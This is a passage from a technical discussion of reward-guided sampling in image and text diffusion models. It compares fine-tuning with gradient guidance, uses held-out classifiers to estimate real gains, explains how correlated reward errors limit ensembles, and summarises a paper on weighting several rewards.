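Fine-tuning left ImageReward almost unchanged but improved both of the other measures more than the gradient did. On the larger SDXL, fine-tuning lowered ImageReward from 1.298 to 1.198, while GenEval rose from 0.649 to 0.676. This supports using different signals in the two stages, but it doesn't isolate the effect, because fine-tuning on many human choices may shift the distribution better than a raw gradient does. A direct test would hold the shift fixed and change only the score used for selection.

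A separate score also helps measure how much of a gain is real. In the toxicity test on MDLM, another text diffusion model, the classifier used for selection rated 23% of texts as toxic with four particles, and a held-out classifier rated 29% as toxic. With eight particles and better intermediate rewards, those figures rose to 65% and 52%, an increase of 42 percentage points for the classifier used for selection and 23 for the held-out one.

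A second score helps only if its errors differ from the first one's. If two scores have equally large errors with correlation ρ, averaging them leaves (1 + ρ)/2 of the error variance, which is half when ρ = 0 and 95% when ρ = 0.9. ImageReward and HPS may be a poor pair for guided pictures, since *Guidance Matters* found that both tend to be higher when the guidance weight is large. The errors are more likely to differ between a unit test and a reward model, or between a judge and a set of human labels.

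*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several scores in one target instead of assigning them to separate stages. It raises the base distribution to a power and multiplies it by the exponential of a weighted sum of rewards. It sets the weights using a small set of verified answers, so an unreliable reward can count for less. The paper also finds that the correlation between the rewards' errors matters a lot, so adding more reward models that make the same errors would help little.
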